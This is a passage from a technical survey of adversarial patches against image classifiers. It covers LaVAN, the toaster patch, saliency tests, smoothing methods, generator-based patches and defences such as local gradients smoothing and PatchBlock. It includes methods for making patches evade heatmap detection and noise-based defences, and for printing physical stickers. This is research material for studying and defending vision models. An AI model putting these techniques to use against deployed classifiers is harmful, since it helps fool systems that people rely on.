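The experiments used five ImageNet classifiers: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. Brown and colleagues ran two white-box tests. In the first, they trained a patch on a single model and tested it on that model. In the second, they trained one patch on all five models and averaged its success over them. For the black-box test, they trained a patch on four models and tested it on the fifth. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster.

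For each patch size, they placed the patch at a random position in each of 400 test images and counted a success when the model ranked the target class first. With 400 images, a measured rate of 90% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) summarises the white-box curves as about 90% success for a patch that covers about 10% of the image, which is a disc about 107 pixels across in a picture 299 pixels wide.

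The toaster photograph was much less effective than the optimised patches at changing the label, so the patches must do more than show a noticeable picture of a toaster.

In the published code, the black-box test uses VGG19, which is left out of training. But the four training models include VGG16, which has the same design with three fewer layers, so success on VGG19 is weak evidence that a patch would work on an unfamiliar design.

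For the tabletop demonstration, Brown and colleagues printed the five-model patch on a standard colour printer. VGG16 classified the photograph without the sticker as "banana" with 97% confidence, and the one with it as "toaster" with 99% confidence. This too was a white-box attack, since VGG16 was one of the five training models. Brown and colleagues gave two photographs and a video as evidence, but no success rate over many scenes. According to a note beside the printable version, the sticker should be kept within 20 degrees of upright, which is close to the range of rotations used in training.

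They also tried a black-box attack in the physical world, on a phone app called Demitasse. The patch had some effect, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture. One possible reason, they suggest, is that they had not restricted the patch to colours a printer reproduces well, as Sharif and colleagues had done for the eyeglass frames.

Brown and colleagues disguised their patches by penalising the squared distance from a tie-dye pattern in the loss, and by applying a peace-sign mask. They write that the disguised patches kept much of their effectiveness. Karmon and colleagues, however, read the results as showing that a disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image to reach roughly 90% success, more than three times the area of an undisguised one.

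### LaVAN: a smaller patch with fewer demands

Karmon and colleagues wanted to know how small a patch could be if it did not have to work when printed or against unknown models. They attacked Inception-v3 with a 42 by 42 pixel square that covered 2.0% of a 299 by 299 pixel image. They placed it near the corners to keep it off the main object.

Their objective uses the logits $z$ directly. It raises the logit of the target class $\hat y$ and lowers that of the leading class $y$. Each step adds a multiple of the gradient to the patch content $\delta$:

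$$\delta \leftarrow \delta+\epsilon\,\nabla_\delta\big(z_{\hat y}(x')-z_{y}(x')\big)$$

The algorithm as printed subtracts this gradient, which would push the prediction away from the target. Karmon and colleagues state the objective as a maximisation, so the gradient must be added. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) also restates the attack as a maximisation.

The class $y$ has to be either the original class or the highest-scoring class other than the target. If $y$ were always the current top class, the two terms would cancel as soon as the target became the top class, and training would stop before the classifier assigned the target high confidence.

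This loss is closer to the one from 2017 than it looks. The gradient of a log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p_{\hat y}=\nabla z_{\hat y}-\sum_k p_k \nabla z_k$$

When the classifier is almost certain of the original class, that class dominates the sum, and the expression is nearly $\nabla z_{\hat y}-\nabla z_y$, the same direction as in LaVAN. Later in training, as the target's probability approaches 1, the log-probability gradient shrinks towards zero, while the difference of logits can keep growing. Karmon and colleagues chose logits to separate the classes from one another and speed up convergence.

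In the first experiment, they made a separate patch for each combination of photograph, target class and location. They stopped when the model gave the target at least 90% confidence, or after 10,000 rounds. The attack reached that confidence in 79% of 110 combinations, although they report 75 out of 100 elsewhere in the paper. The target ranked first in 91% of cases, and the model predicted a class other than the original in 98%.

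These patches worked only at the position and in the photograph they were optimised for, because the optimisation did not reward them for working anywhere else. When Karmon and colleagues moved a patch by a single pixel, the model again predicted the original class with high confidence. Patches also failed in other photographs unless they were moved together with a wide border of the original photograph.

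To make universal patches, they picked a random location and a random photograph from a set of 100 at every step. They stopped once the patch had succeeded with at least 90% confidence 30 times in a row. This is essentially EOT with varying position and scene but fixed size and angle.

They tested the universal patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. Patches with unrestricted pixel values, including values that no image file can store, made the target rank first in 89% of cases, but it reached 90% confidence in only 43%. With valid pixel values, the target ranked first in 74.1% of cases. When they slid each unrestricted patch across the whole image, the target reached 90% confidence at 82% of positions on average, so the corner seems to be a difficult position.

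The two experiments explain why secondary accounts disagree about whether LaVAN patches can be moved. The single-image patches cannot, and the universal ones can.

### What universality costs

In *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, Hayes (2018) independently reimplemented both attacks and ran them on the same three models, using 400 images and a confidence threshold of 90%. The table gives the share of images on which each attack succeeded.

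| Attack | Model | 2% patch | 5% patch | 10% patch | 25% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaVAN, one patch per image | VGG-19 | 71.4 | 88.2 | 99.8 | 100 |
| LaVAN, one patch per image | ResNet-101 | 67.5 | 94.0 | 98.8 | 100 |
| LaVAN, one patch per image | Inception-v3 | 57.5 | 90.7 | 99.0 | 100 |
| Universal toaster patch | VGG-19 | 55.1 | 68.4 | 91.0 | 100 |
| Universal toaster patch | ResNet-101 | 29.6 | 55.6 | 88.2 | 100 |
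| Universal toaster patch | Inception-v3 | 19.8 | 67.8 | 80.4 | 100 |

On Inception-v3, the universal attack succeeded about a third as often as the single-image attack when the patch covered 2% of the image, but equally often when it covered 25%. An attacker who needs a single sticker that works in every scene can therefore make up for the lower success rate by using a larger one.

Hayes writes that he replicated the published results, but some of his figures are lower. On Inception-v3, the single-image LaVAN attack reached 57.5%, compared with the published 79%, and the 10% toaster patch reached 80.4%, compared with 90%. He stopped the LaVAN attack early when it no longer improved, which may explain part of its shortfall.

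Hayes's universal toaster patch did much worse at 2% than Karmon and colleagues' universal patches did on the same model. The comparison is loose, because the target classes and positions differ and Hayes appears to count only confident successes. But Athalye and colleagues' finding about wide ranges would predict a difference in this direction, because a toaster patch has to work at many sizes and angles, while a LaVAN patch is always upright and the same size.

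Naseer and colleagues ran the single-image attack on all 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet validation set, with at most 1,000 steps per image. A 42-pixel patch near the border, about 2% of the image, reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 from 75.6% to 11.0%, and a 60-pixel patch, about 4%, reduced it to 0.8%. The strong result at 2% therefore did not depend on a small sample or a very long search.

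### Does the patch stand out to the network?

Brown and colleagues suggested that patches work because they are far more salient than any real object, meaning that they count more towards the label a network chooses. They reasoned that a network has to learn which item in an image is the most salient, because an ImageNet photograph may show several things but has only one correct label. The toaster photograph's poor performance fits this explanation but does not test it.

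Karmon and colleagues disputed it with a gradient experiment. They took patched photographs that the network misclassified and changed pixels across the whole picture, step by step, until the prediction changed back. The changes pushed the prediction towards the original class in one version and away from the target class in the other. They then mapped where the changes had been largest. For a sports car that the network had labelled "iPod" with 98% confidence, the changes were concentrated on the front of the car, with almost none on the patch.

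They repeated this with 28 universal patches on 100 photographs each. In each map they found the 42 by 42 window with the most activity, measured either by its largest value or by the sum of its values. They then checked whether that window overlapped the patch.

| Patch values | Direction of repair | Overlap, largest value | Overlap, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Towards original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
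| Unrestricted | Away from target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid pixels | Towards original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid pixels | Away from target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

A window chosen at random would sometimes overlap the patch too. Of the 258 × 258 = 66,564 possible windows, 42 × 42 = 1,764, or about 2.7%, touch a patch in the corner. Each percentage in the table refers to 1,400 photographs, so chance alone would produce about 37 overlaps. Six of the eight measurements correspond to between 2 and 10 overlaps, well below chance. The other two correspond to about 75, twice the chance level. For patches with valid pixel values, then, the summed activity points to the patch more often than a random choice would, though still rarely.

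The figures below chance probably arise because a network's gradients are weak in the corner, with or without a patch. Karmon and colleagues chose the corner because it seldom contains the main object. A fairer baseline would be how often the most active window falls in the same corner of an unpatched photograph.

A more basic problem with using gradients to settle the question is that they measure the effect of slight changes to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to the current output. Suppose a patch adds 10 to the toaster logit and sits exactly at a peak, where the gradient inside the patch is zero. Removing the patch would still lower the logit by 10. Optimisation pushes a patch towards such a peak, so we should expect weak target gradients inside a successful patch. The test can show that the smallest change that corrects the error often lies outside the patch, but it cannot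 rule out the patch as the cause. The patch must be the cause, because nothing else in the photograph changed.

Hayes found the opposite pattern when he made the map with guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals on the way back through the network. This map showed dense clusters around the patch. His defence blacks out these dense regions and classifies the picture again. On VGG-19 it removed the effect of 98.0% of successful targeted LaVAN patches and 95.9% of toaster patches when they covered 2% of the image. It worked on only 63.0% of untargeted patches, which Hayes had stopped optimising as soon as the label changed. Patches that are barely strong enough to change the label thus seem to stand out less.

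Naseer and colleagues ran the same defence on Inception-v3, the model Karmon and colleagues had tested. With the defence, the model scored higher on photographs with a 42-pixel LaVAN patch (67.7%) than on clean ones (52.8%). According to Naseer and colleagues, the defence blacks out the real object in a clean photograph because the map marks it, whereas in a patched photograph the map marks the patch and the object survives. This supports Brown and colleagues, because in many photographs the patch replaced the object in the map.

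Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018), in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*, measured the effect with Grad-CAM, a widely used method for drawing heatmaps of what supports a class. Grad-CAM takes the feature grid of a late layer, where $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature $k$ at position $(i,j)$. It averages the gradient of the class logit $z_c$ over the grid to get one weight per feature, and adds up the weighted features at each position:

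$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad G_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

In a network that ends with average pooling and one linear layer, the weights $\alpha_k$ are proportional to the weights of that last layer. A heatmap of the final grid then shows, up to a constant, the positive part of the local logits, which PatchGuard also examines.

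Subramanya and colleagues put a 64 by 64 pixel patch in the top left corner of each ImageNet validation photograph. The patch covered 8.2% of the image, but on VGG-19 it received 76.3% of the heatmap's total for the target class. On smaller samples, with the patch in the top right corner, the share was 61.9% for ResNet-34 and 71.3% for DenseNet-121.

They then added the heatmap's total inside the patch to the loss as a penalty, to produce a patch that fooled the classifier without standing out in the heatmap. On VGG-19, the patch's share of the heatmap fell to 6.8%, less than its share of the image area, while targeted success fell from almost 100% of photographs to 77.9%. Success fell less on the other two networks, to 90.3% on ResNet-34, with 8.2% of the heatmap inside the patch, and to 93.6% on DenseNet-121, with 5.3%.

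Wide receptive fields may explain how this is possible. They let a patch create evidence for the target class far from the patch itself, and the heatmap then marks those other places. In a network like BagNet, which has small receptive fields, a patch could shift its evidence by only a few positions.

Some patches receive little of the heatmap even when they are optimised without a penalty for appearing in it. Subramanya and colleagues made ordinary universal patches for each of the 20 classes in PASCAL VOC, a smaller photograph collection, and tested them on a network trained to produce more accurate heatmaps. Seventeen of the patches received between 48% and 98% of the heatmap. The other three received 16.9% (horse), 1.1% (potted plant) and 0.0% (bus), although each succeeded in more than 92% of photographs.

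A more direct test than using gradients is to cover parts of the picture with a small black square and measure how far the target's score drops. On the same network, 80.4% of the total drop fell inside an ordinary patch. For patches with the Grad-CAM penalty, the figure was still 31.6%, almost four times their share of the area. However, a small square hides only part of a patch, and the rest may be enough to keep the wrong label in place.

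Brown and colleagues' description therefore fits most ordinary patches, but a patch can succeed without standing out in a heatmap. None of these experiments tests their explanation that training with one label per photograph makes networks detect the most salient item. They predicted from this explanation that object detectors, models that locate and label each object separately, would detect a toaster patch as a toaster without its affecting the detection of other objects. Attackers have since optimised patches to hide people or dogs from detectors. *We Can Always Catch You* (2021) reports that such patches often have much higher Grad-CAM scores than the rest of the image for the class they suppress. A bright area in a heatmap can thus mark pixels that matter to a class without showing whether they count for or against it.

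## Why pixel-optimised patches often look like noise

Researchers have described the early patches in different ways. Naseer and colleagues based a defence on their observation that LaVAN patches and toaster patches both add concentrated high-frequency noise, in which colours change sharply from one pixel to the next. Karmon and colleagues saw fur, eyes, beaks and small versions of the target object in many of their LaVAN patches. They also thought Brown and colleagues' patches somewhat resembled the target class.

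### What the early patches looked like

These descriptions partly concern different patches. Naseer and colleagues used single-image LaVAN patches, while Karmon and colleagues described their 28 universal patches, with one valid-pixel and one unrestricted patch for each of 14 target classes.

| Patch | Photographs | Placement during optimisation | Pixel values | Reported appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
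| LaVAN, one photograph | 1 | Fixed | Valid | High-frequency noise |
| LaVAN, universal | 100 | Random position | Unrestricted | Some features of the target class |
| LaVAN, universal | 100 | Random position | Valid | Clearer fur, eyes and overall shape |
| Toaster patch | Many | Random position, size and angle | Valid | High-frequency noise, with some resemblance to the target |

Features may be clearer at valid pixel values partly because unrestricted patches can raise the target's score through brightness alone. Karmon and colleagues compare such a patch to a bright torch shone into someone's eye. But they judged the patches' resemblance to the target by eye, and they had to rescale the unrestricted patches to display them. Rescaling fits the extreme values into the normal range and reduces the contrast in everything else, which may have hidden some detail.

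A patch can also fit both descriptions, because fur is a fine pattern too. The target class also seems to matter. On photographs of bananas, the valid-pixel patch for "baseball" gave its target an average score of 0.98, while the one for "volcano" gave its target only 0.06. Karmon and colleagues suggest that small patches work better for classes with a local structure, like a baseball, than for classes that depend on a large shape. If they are right, small patches should tend to show textures and parts rather than whole objects.

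Early patches looked most like noise when the attacker optimised them for one photograph and one position, and less so when they had to work in many places.

### No reward for a natural appearance

The toaster objective contains only the probability of "toaster". If a picture-like patch and a patch of static give the same probability, the objective scores them equally, and far more arrangements of pixels look like static than like pictures.

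Static can score higher than a smooth patch. Suppose a network computes its toaster score from four neighbouring pixels with weights of 0.5, −0.3, 0.4 and −0.6, and pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The weights add up to zero, so a uniform patch scores 0 at any brightness. The best patch has the values 1, 0, 1, 0 and scores 0.9. It is striped because the weights alternate in sign. These weights barely affect the score on ordinary photographs, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and their contributions nearly cancel.

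Researchers met the same problem in feature visualisation, a method for seeing what a network has learned. A program starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to activate one part of the network as strongly as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) report in *Feature Visualization* that without further constraints this produces an image full of noise and meaningless high-frequency patterns. After a long optimisation, some of what the network really detects tends to appear, but the fine patterns still dominate. Cadena (2018) describes the results for deep layers as similar to adversarial patterns in *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs*.

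The choice of objective also affects the image. Olah and colleagues got better-looking images by maximising a class's logit than by maximising its probability. The usual explanation is that an optimiser can raise a probability by lowering the scores of the other classes, without adding anything typical of the target. They also mention that softmax may simply make the optimisation harder. Both patch objectives, the log-probability and LaVAN's difference of logits, can likewise be improved by lowering the score of a competing class.

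The missing reward means that nothing stops a patch from becoming noisy. The gradients the optimiser follows explain why it so often ends up with noise when smoother solutions may exist.

### A grid in the gradients

Many classifiers reduce the resolution of an image with strided convolutions. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its window two pixels at a time, so its output is half as wide as its input. Backpropagation spreads the gradient of each output over all the pixels in that output's window. If the window's width is not a multiple of the stride, some pixels lie in more windows than their neighbours. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) pointed out in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* that this uneven overlap can leave a regular pattern in the gradient.

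Take a single row of pixels, a window 3 pixels wide, a stride of 2 and weights that all equal 1:

$$y_j = x_{2j}+x_{2j+1}+x_{2j+2}$$

Suppose each output $y_j$ has a gradient of 1. Pixel $x_2$ lies in the windows of both $y_0$ and $y_1$, so its gradient is 2. Pixel $x_3$ lies only in the window of $y_1$, so its gradient is 1. Away from the ends of the row, the gradients are

$$2,\,1,\,2,\,1,\,\ldots$$

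Now put a second layer of the same kind on top. The values $y_j$ then have gradients of 2, 1, 2, 1. Every even-numbered pixel receives the gradients of two neighbouring outputs, 2 + 1 = 3. Every odd-numbered pixel receives the gradient of one output, which is alternately 2 and 1. The result is

$$3,\,2,\,3,\,1,\,\ldots$$

A third layer gives 4, 3, 5, 2, 5, 3, 4, 1. The largest gradient is now five times the smallest, although all the weights are equal and the calculation uses no picture. In two dimensions, the patterns along the two axes multiply, so the largest gradient is 4 times the smallest after one layer, 9 times after two and 25 times after three. An attacker who follows these gradients changes some pixels much more than their neighbours, and a grid builds up in the patch.

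A real network's learned weights can weaken or strengthen this pattern. Odena and colleagues found that image generators, which use the same operation in the forward direction, have difficulty learning weights that remove the grid completely. Ordinary classifier training does not penalise uneven pixel gradients.

Max pooling, another common way to reduce resolution, keeps only the largest value in each small block. With blocks of two, the values 2, 7, 4, 3 become 7 and 4, and the gradient reaches only the positions that held those two values. The position of the largest value in each block depends on the image, so the gradient pattern is less regular than the one from strided convolutions. Odena and colleagues believe that max pooling causes the disorganised high-frequency noise they saw alongside the checkerboards.

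The networks attacked with patches differ in these respects. Inception-v3, which Karmon and colleagues attacked, starts with a convolution that has a window of 3 and a stride of 2, as in the example. VGG-19 has no strided convolutions and reduces resolution only by max pooling over non-overlapping blocks. Uneven overlap between strided windows therefore cannot explain noisy images made with VGG-19.

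Odena and colleagues also report two experiments that support their account. The first used DeepDream, a program that changes a picture to strengthen whatever features a network detects in it. The pictures had severe artefacts when the program applied the network at the same position in every step, and weaker ones when it shifted the position at each step. In the second, they trained GANs with different discriminators. The generated images had strong checkerboards when the discriminator's first layer had a stride of 2, and very mild ones when that layer was an ordinary convolution. This is good evidence that strides can be a cause of the checkerboards, because changing the layer changed the pattern.

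Shifting helps because it evens out the gradients. Moving the gradients 2, 1, 2, 1 by one pixel gives 1, 2, 1, 2, and the average of the two rows is 1.5 everywhere. For two layers, the average over four shifts is 2.25 everywhere. Expectation over transformation has the same effect, because random placement lines the patch up differently with the network's grid at each step. This may be one reason why universal LaVAN patches show more recognisable features than single-image ones. But Karmon and colleagues varied the photograph and the position together, so their results can't separate the two effects.

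Gradient artefacts are probably not the whole cause. Olah and colleagues say strided convolutions and pooling are an important part of the cause, but they do not fully understand why the high-frequency patterns form. Odena and colleagues suggest that uneven gradients might make adversarial examples worse, since small changes to a few sensitive pixels could have a large effect, but they did not test this.

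### Patterns that people do not notice

Even without gradient artefacts, a patch could look strange if the network relies on patterns that people overlook. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that standard classifiers do this. They slightly altered training photographs so that a classifier assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. The new labels looked wrong to people, but a new network trained only on these photographs classified ordinary test photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to predict the class in ordinary photographs.

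Adversarial training discourages a network from using such patterns. At each step, the training program makes small changes to the photographs to mislead the current network, then trains the network to classify the altered photographs correctly. Any pattern that a small change can erase or imitate becomes unreliable. The pixel gradients of networks trained this way tend to follow the outlines and parts of objects, whereas those of standard networks look mostly like noise. Two networks with the same strides and pooling layers can differ in this way, so the gradients depend on what a network has learned as well as how it is built.

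The evidence from Ilyas and colleagues concerns faint changes across a whole image. A patch can also contain large, high-contrast shapes, so it does not have to rely on subtle patterns. The fur and eyes in the LaVAN patches suggest that optimisation also finds some features that people would recognise. Patterns that people overlook need not be fine-grained.

### Smooth patterns can also fool classifiers

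Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) found in *Guessing Smart* that an attack that uses no gradients did better when restricted to smooth changes, which suggests that adversarial changes do not have to be high-frequency. The attacker sees only the label that the classifier returns. The attack starts from a picture of the target class and moves towards the original photograph in small steps, trying random changes while keeping the target label. The standard version draws the change to every pixel independently, which produces static. Brunner and colleagues instead drew the changes from Perlin noise, a smooth, cloud-like pattern from computer graphics.

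Brunner and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with Inception-v3, and counted a success if the attack produced an adversarial image close enough to the original within 15,000 queries. The success rate was 33% with independent random changes and 57% with Perlin noise, which is smoother. This shows that adversarial images don't need fine detail. It doesn't show that smooth changes work better than fine patterns found with gradients, because the comparison was only with random patterns. Brunner and colleagues also note that the altered images of Athalye and colleagues, which remain adversarial when the view changes, seem at first glance to contain very little high-frequency noise.

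Wujunde (2019), in *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions*, made a more direct comparison. Wujunde suspected that fine noise comes from the particular network's structure and should therefore fail on other networks, while smooth patterns should transfer. The reasoning is partly mistaken because it attributes the grid to every convolutional layer, whereas Odena and colleagues found that layers with a stride of 1 dampen it, and all the convolutions in VGG-19 have a stride of 1. The prediction can still be tested regardless of where the noise comes from.

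The test used whole images rather than patches. Wujunde used six methods to optimise images until VGG-19 labelled them "starfish", then tested 100 images from each method on four other networks and on Clarifai.com, a commercial classification service. Researchers call an image a fooling image if it means nothing to a person but receives a confident label.

Two of the methods draw the picture with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour. Nearby coordinates usually give similar colours, so a simple CPPN can draw only smooth pictures. One method adjusted the CPPN's weights with gradients from VGG-19, and the other used an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps those that score well. The table shows how often other systems also returned "starfish".

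| How the image was made | Four other networks (%) | Clarifai.com (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, no constraint | 1–2 | 0 |
| Pixels, with random small transformations | 67–79 | 51 |
| Fourier parameterisation | 72–83 | 62 |
| Fourier parameterisation and transformations | 78–83 | 67 |
| CPPN, adjusted with gradients | 91–96 | 86 |
| CPPN, evolved | 0–1 | 0 |

With 100 images per method, a result near 70% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, so the test can't show whether transformations or the Fourier method works better. The gap between unconstrained images and the ones that transferred is far too large to be due to chance.

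Smoothness alone is not enough to make an image transfer. The evolved images came from the same kind of network as the most successful images, but they almost never transferred. Wujunde does not explain the failure. An evolutionary search may accept any smooth pattern that happens to work on VGG-19, but nobody tested this.

It is also unclear how far the successful images count as "fooling", since feature visualisation uses the same transformations and Fourier method to make a class's features visible. If an image contains star-shaped arms, "starfish" is a reasonable label for other networks to give it. Wujunde reports no test of what people saw in the images, and the comparison covers only this one class.

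Wujunde also compared activations in the last convolutional layers of VGG-19 and found that their averages and variances differed between smooth and noisy images, although the network gave both the same label. Wujunde tentatively suggests that smooth images transfer better because they are closer to natural photographs, on which different networks agree more. The study is a single-author preprint, and its results may not apply to patches.

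### Making patches smoother

The most common remedy is to penalise total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(p)=\sum_{i,j}|p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j}|+\sum_{i,j}|p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j}|$$

The attacker adds $\lambda\,TV(p)$ to the loss, where $TV(p)$ is the total variation of the patch $p$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A 4 by 4 grid has 12 horizontal and 12 vertical pairs of neighbours. In a black-and-white checkerboard, every pair differs by 1, so the total variation is 24. If the left half is black and the right half white, only the 4 pairs across the middle differ, so the total variation is 4. Both patterns have eight black and eight white pixels, but the penalty for the checkerboard is six times as large.

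A gradual change from black to white across the four columns also scores 4. The penalty depends on how much the brightness changes in total, not on how abruptly, so it permits large shapes with sharp borders. Every border still adds to the penalty, and Olah and colleagues warn that such penalties discourage real edges along with noise. Blurring the image after every step has the same drawback. A bilateral filter, which smooths areas of similar colour but preserves strong edges, reduces the problem slightly.

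Smoother patches also suit physical attacks, because printing and photography weaken fine patterns most, as Kurakin and colleagues found. Researchers still use a total-variation penalty for printed patches. *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses it in an attack on robot control models. The penalty does not always work. In an ablation by researchers who made patches with a pretrained GAN, pixel-optimised patches stayed noisy despite it.

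Fourier parameterisation leaves the objective alone and changes the search. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. The attacker adjusts the strengths of these waves and not the pixels:

$$p=\mathcal{F}^{-1}(s\odot\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ contains the numbers the attacker adjusts, $s$ is a fixed scale for each frequency, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ adds the waves to form the image. In photographs, fine waves are much weaker than broad ones, so $s$ is small at high frequencies.

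In each step, the scale shrinks both the gradient that reaches $\theta$ and the effect of the resulting change on the image. If a wave 16 times as fine has a scale 1/16 as large, the same gradient changes its strength in the image by only 1/256 as much. This affects which solution the program is likely to reach, but Olah and colleagues stress that it doesn't change the objective or its best solutions. Fine detail can still build up if successive gradients keep adding to it.

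The deep image prior replaces the pixels with an untrained neural network. Its inventors, Ulyanov and colleagues, had noticed that a convolutional network with random weights learns to reproduce a natural image faster than an unnatural one. A convolution applies the same small filters everywhere, which favours repeated textures over unrelated pixels. Gittings, Schneider and Collomosse (2019), in *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior*, used the idea to make patches. They fed a fixed noise image $N$ into a network $G_\theta$, pasted the output into a photograph and adjusted the network's weights until the classifier reported the target class:

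$$\min_\theta\; J\big(m\odot G_\theta(N)+(1-m)\odot x,\;\hat y\big)$$

The network has not been trained on photographs before the attack begins, so any bias toward natural textures comes from its structure. Once the patch is finished, the attacker can discard the network.

Gittings and colleagues optimised each patch on 999 photographs from different classes and tested it at random positions in new photographs. They repeated this for ten target classes, with VGG-19 and a GoogLeNet model. The patches worked about as well as those made with the method of Brown and colleagues, and better than a pasted photograph of the target object. Gittings and colleagues did not measure whether people found their patches more natural.

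The deep image prior did show an advantage for faint changes across a whole image. On VGG-19, 45% of the images made with it remained adversarial after a random rotation of up to half a degree, compared with 5% for a widely used attack by Carlini and Wagner, which changes pixels directly. But another pixel-based attack, DeepFool, reached 37%, and a version of the fast gradient method with large, visible changes reached 76%. Robustness therefore depends on the strength of a change as well as its smoothness, and a patch attacker can already make strong changes.

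A stronger remedy is to use a generator trained on photographs. Olah and colleagues write that this gives the most photorealistic visualisations, but that it may be unclear which features come from the network under study and which from the generator. Similarly, if a patch made with such a generator shows a convincing dog's face, the face may reflect what the classifier responds to, or merely what the generator tends to produce.

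### Defences that look for noise

Defenders can use a patch's noisy look to find it. Local gradients smoothing, a method by Naseer and colleagues, searches for areas where neighbouring pixels differ strongly. The gradients in its name are these differences between pixels, not the network's gradients.

The defence measures the size of the difference at each pixel and rescales the results so that the largest in the image is 1 and the smallest 0. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels. Where a block's average is 0.1 or less, it sets the values to zero. It uses the remaining values $g$ to darken the image:

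$$x'=x\odot(1-\lambda g)$$

With $\lambda=2.3$, the setting that worked best against patches, a pixel with a value of 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and one with a value above about 0.43 turns black.

The defence raised Inception-v3's accuracy against single-image LaVAN patches from 11.0% to 70.9% for patches covering 2% of the image, and from 0.8% to 69.4% for those covering 4%. It lowered accuracy on clean photographs by 4.6 points because it also darkens some natural textures. Naseer and colleagues also tested it on 1,000 images in which a toaster patch covering 10% of the area had fooled the network with at least 90% confidence. The defence restored the correct label in 90.5% of them.

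Smoothing the whole image to reduce its total variation barely helped. Accuracy under the 2% LaVAN patch was 14.5% at best. This smoothing removes small variations, but the large differences inside a patch remain.

Naseer and colleagues also tested the defence against an attack that applies it in the forward pass but ignores it when computing gradients. The attack succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% without a defence. This result probably overstates the protection, because ignoring the defence is a good approximation only if it changes the image very little, and this defence can turn most of a patch black. Apart from the block threshold, its formulas are differentiable almost everywhere, so an attacker could include them in the gradient. A simpler option would be to penalise rough patches.

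A patch made of large, flat shapes could stay below the threshold and pass through the defence unchanged. If a block contains one straight border between black and white, and no contrast in the picture is stronger, the value is 1 in one of the 15 columns and 0 in the others. The average is about 0.07, so the defence leaves the block alone. A fine checkerboard averages close to 1, so the defence turns it black. Naseer and colleagues did not test whether a patch of large, flat shapes would still fool the classifier.

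Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, look for a different statistical trace. Their defence slides a window, typically 50 pixels wide, across the image and estimates the mutual information between each window and its neighbours:

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

This measures how well the pixel values in one place predict those in another, and is zero if they are independent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report unusually high values where a window overlaps a patch. An isolation forest, a set of decision trees that separates unusual cases from the rest, then picks out the most abnormal windows, about 1% by default. The defence simplifies these windows by using singular value decomposition to break them into simple patterns and dropping the weakest.

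Against a toaster-type patch, the defence raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean photographs. Local gradients smoothing reached 53.9% against the same attack. The defence also raised a vision transformer's accuracy from 0% to 77.9%. It took about 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop and 0.32 seconds on a small embedded computer.

How well PatchBlock would perform against smoother patches is hard to predict. Neighbouring pixels in truly random static have no mutual information, so the high values suggest that patches contain structure, and a smooth patch might contain even more. But estimates from small samples tend to be too high for noisy data, so the high values could partly reflect noise.

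Of the patches tested, AdvYOLO came closest to a smoother patch. It hides people from object detectors and was optimised with a total-variation penalty. On one dataset, PatchBlock raised the detector's score from 14.3% to 92.9%. These figures are almost exactly 2 and 13 out of 14, so the test may have been very small. The classifier tests used only LaVAN and the patch of Brown and colleagues. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence but report no results for patches optimised to evade it.

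## Networks trained to produce patches

An attacker who optimises pixels has to repeat the whole search for every new patch. For example, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made *ImageNet-Patch*, a set of ready-to-use patches for testing classifiers. They optimised each patch for 5,000 rounds on 20 photographs and three networks, a total of 300,000 gradient computations.

With a trained patch generator, the attacker does most of the work in advance by adjusting the weights $\theta$ of a network $G_\theta$ until the patches it outputs mislead the classifier on average:

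$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x,s}\big[J(A(G_\theta(s),x),\hat y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the generator's input, which may be a small picture, random noise or the photograph under attack. $A$ pastes the patch into the photograph $x$, and $J$ is the loss for the target class $\hat y$. Gittings et al. also adjusted a network's weights, but only for one patch at a time. With a generator, the attacker keeps the trained network and uses it to produce a new patch from each new input in a single pass. Xiao et al. and Poursaeed et al. had already trained generators this way in 2018 to produce faint perturbations of whole images.

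### From a scrawl to a patch

*Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches* (Liu, Liu et al., 2019) introduces PS-GAN, which turns a seed patch, such as a small doodle, into a similar-looking patch that misleads a classifier. Real traffic signs often have scrawls and stickers on them, and the patches are meant to pass for these.

The generator $G$ is a U-Net, a network that compresses a picture and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. A discriminator $D$ judges whether the patched photograph looks like an ordinary one. An attention map $M(x)$, which Liu and colleagues compute with Grad-CAM on the network VGG16, marks the region that matters most for the classification, and the patch goes there. If $\delta$ is the seed and $\tilde x$ is the photograph with $G(\delta)$ pasted at that place, the full objective is

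$$\min_G\max_D\; L_{GAN}+\lambda L_{patch}+\gamma L_{adv}$$

with three terms:

$$L_{GAN}=\mathbb{E}[\log D(\delta,x)]+\mathbb{E}[\log(1-D(\delta,\tilde x))]$$

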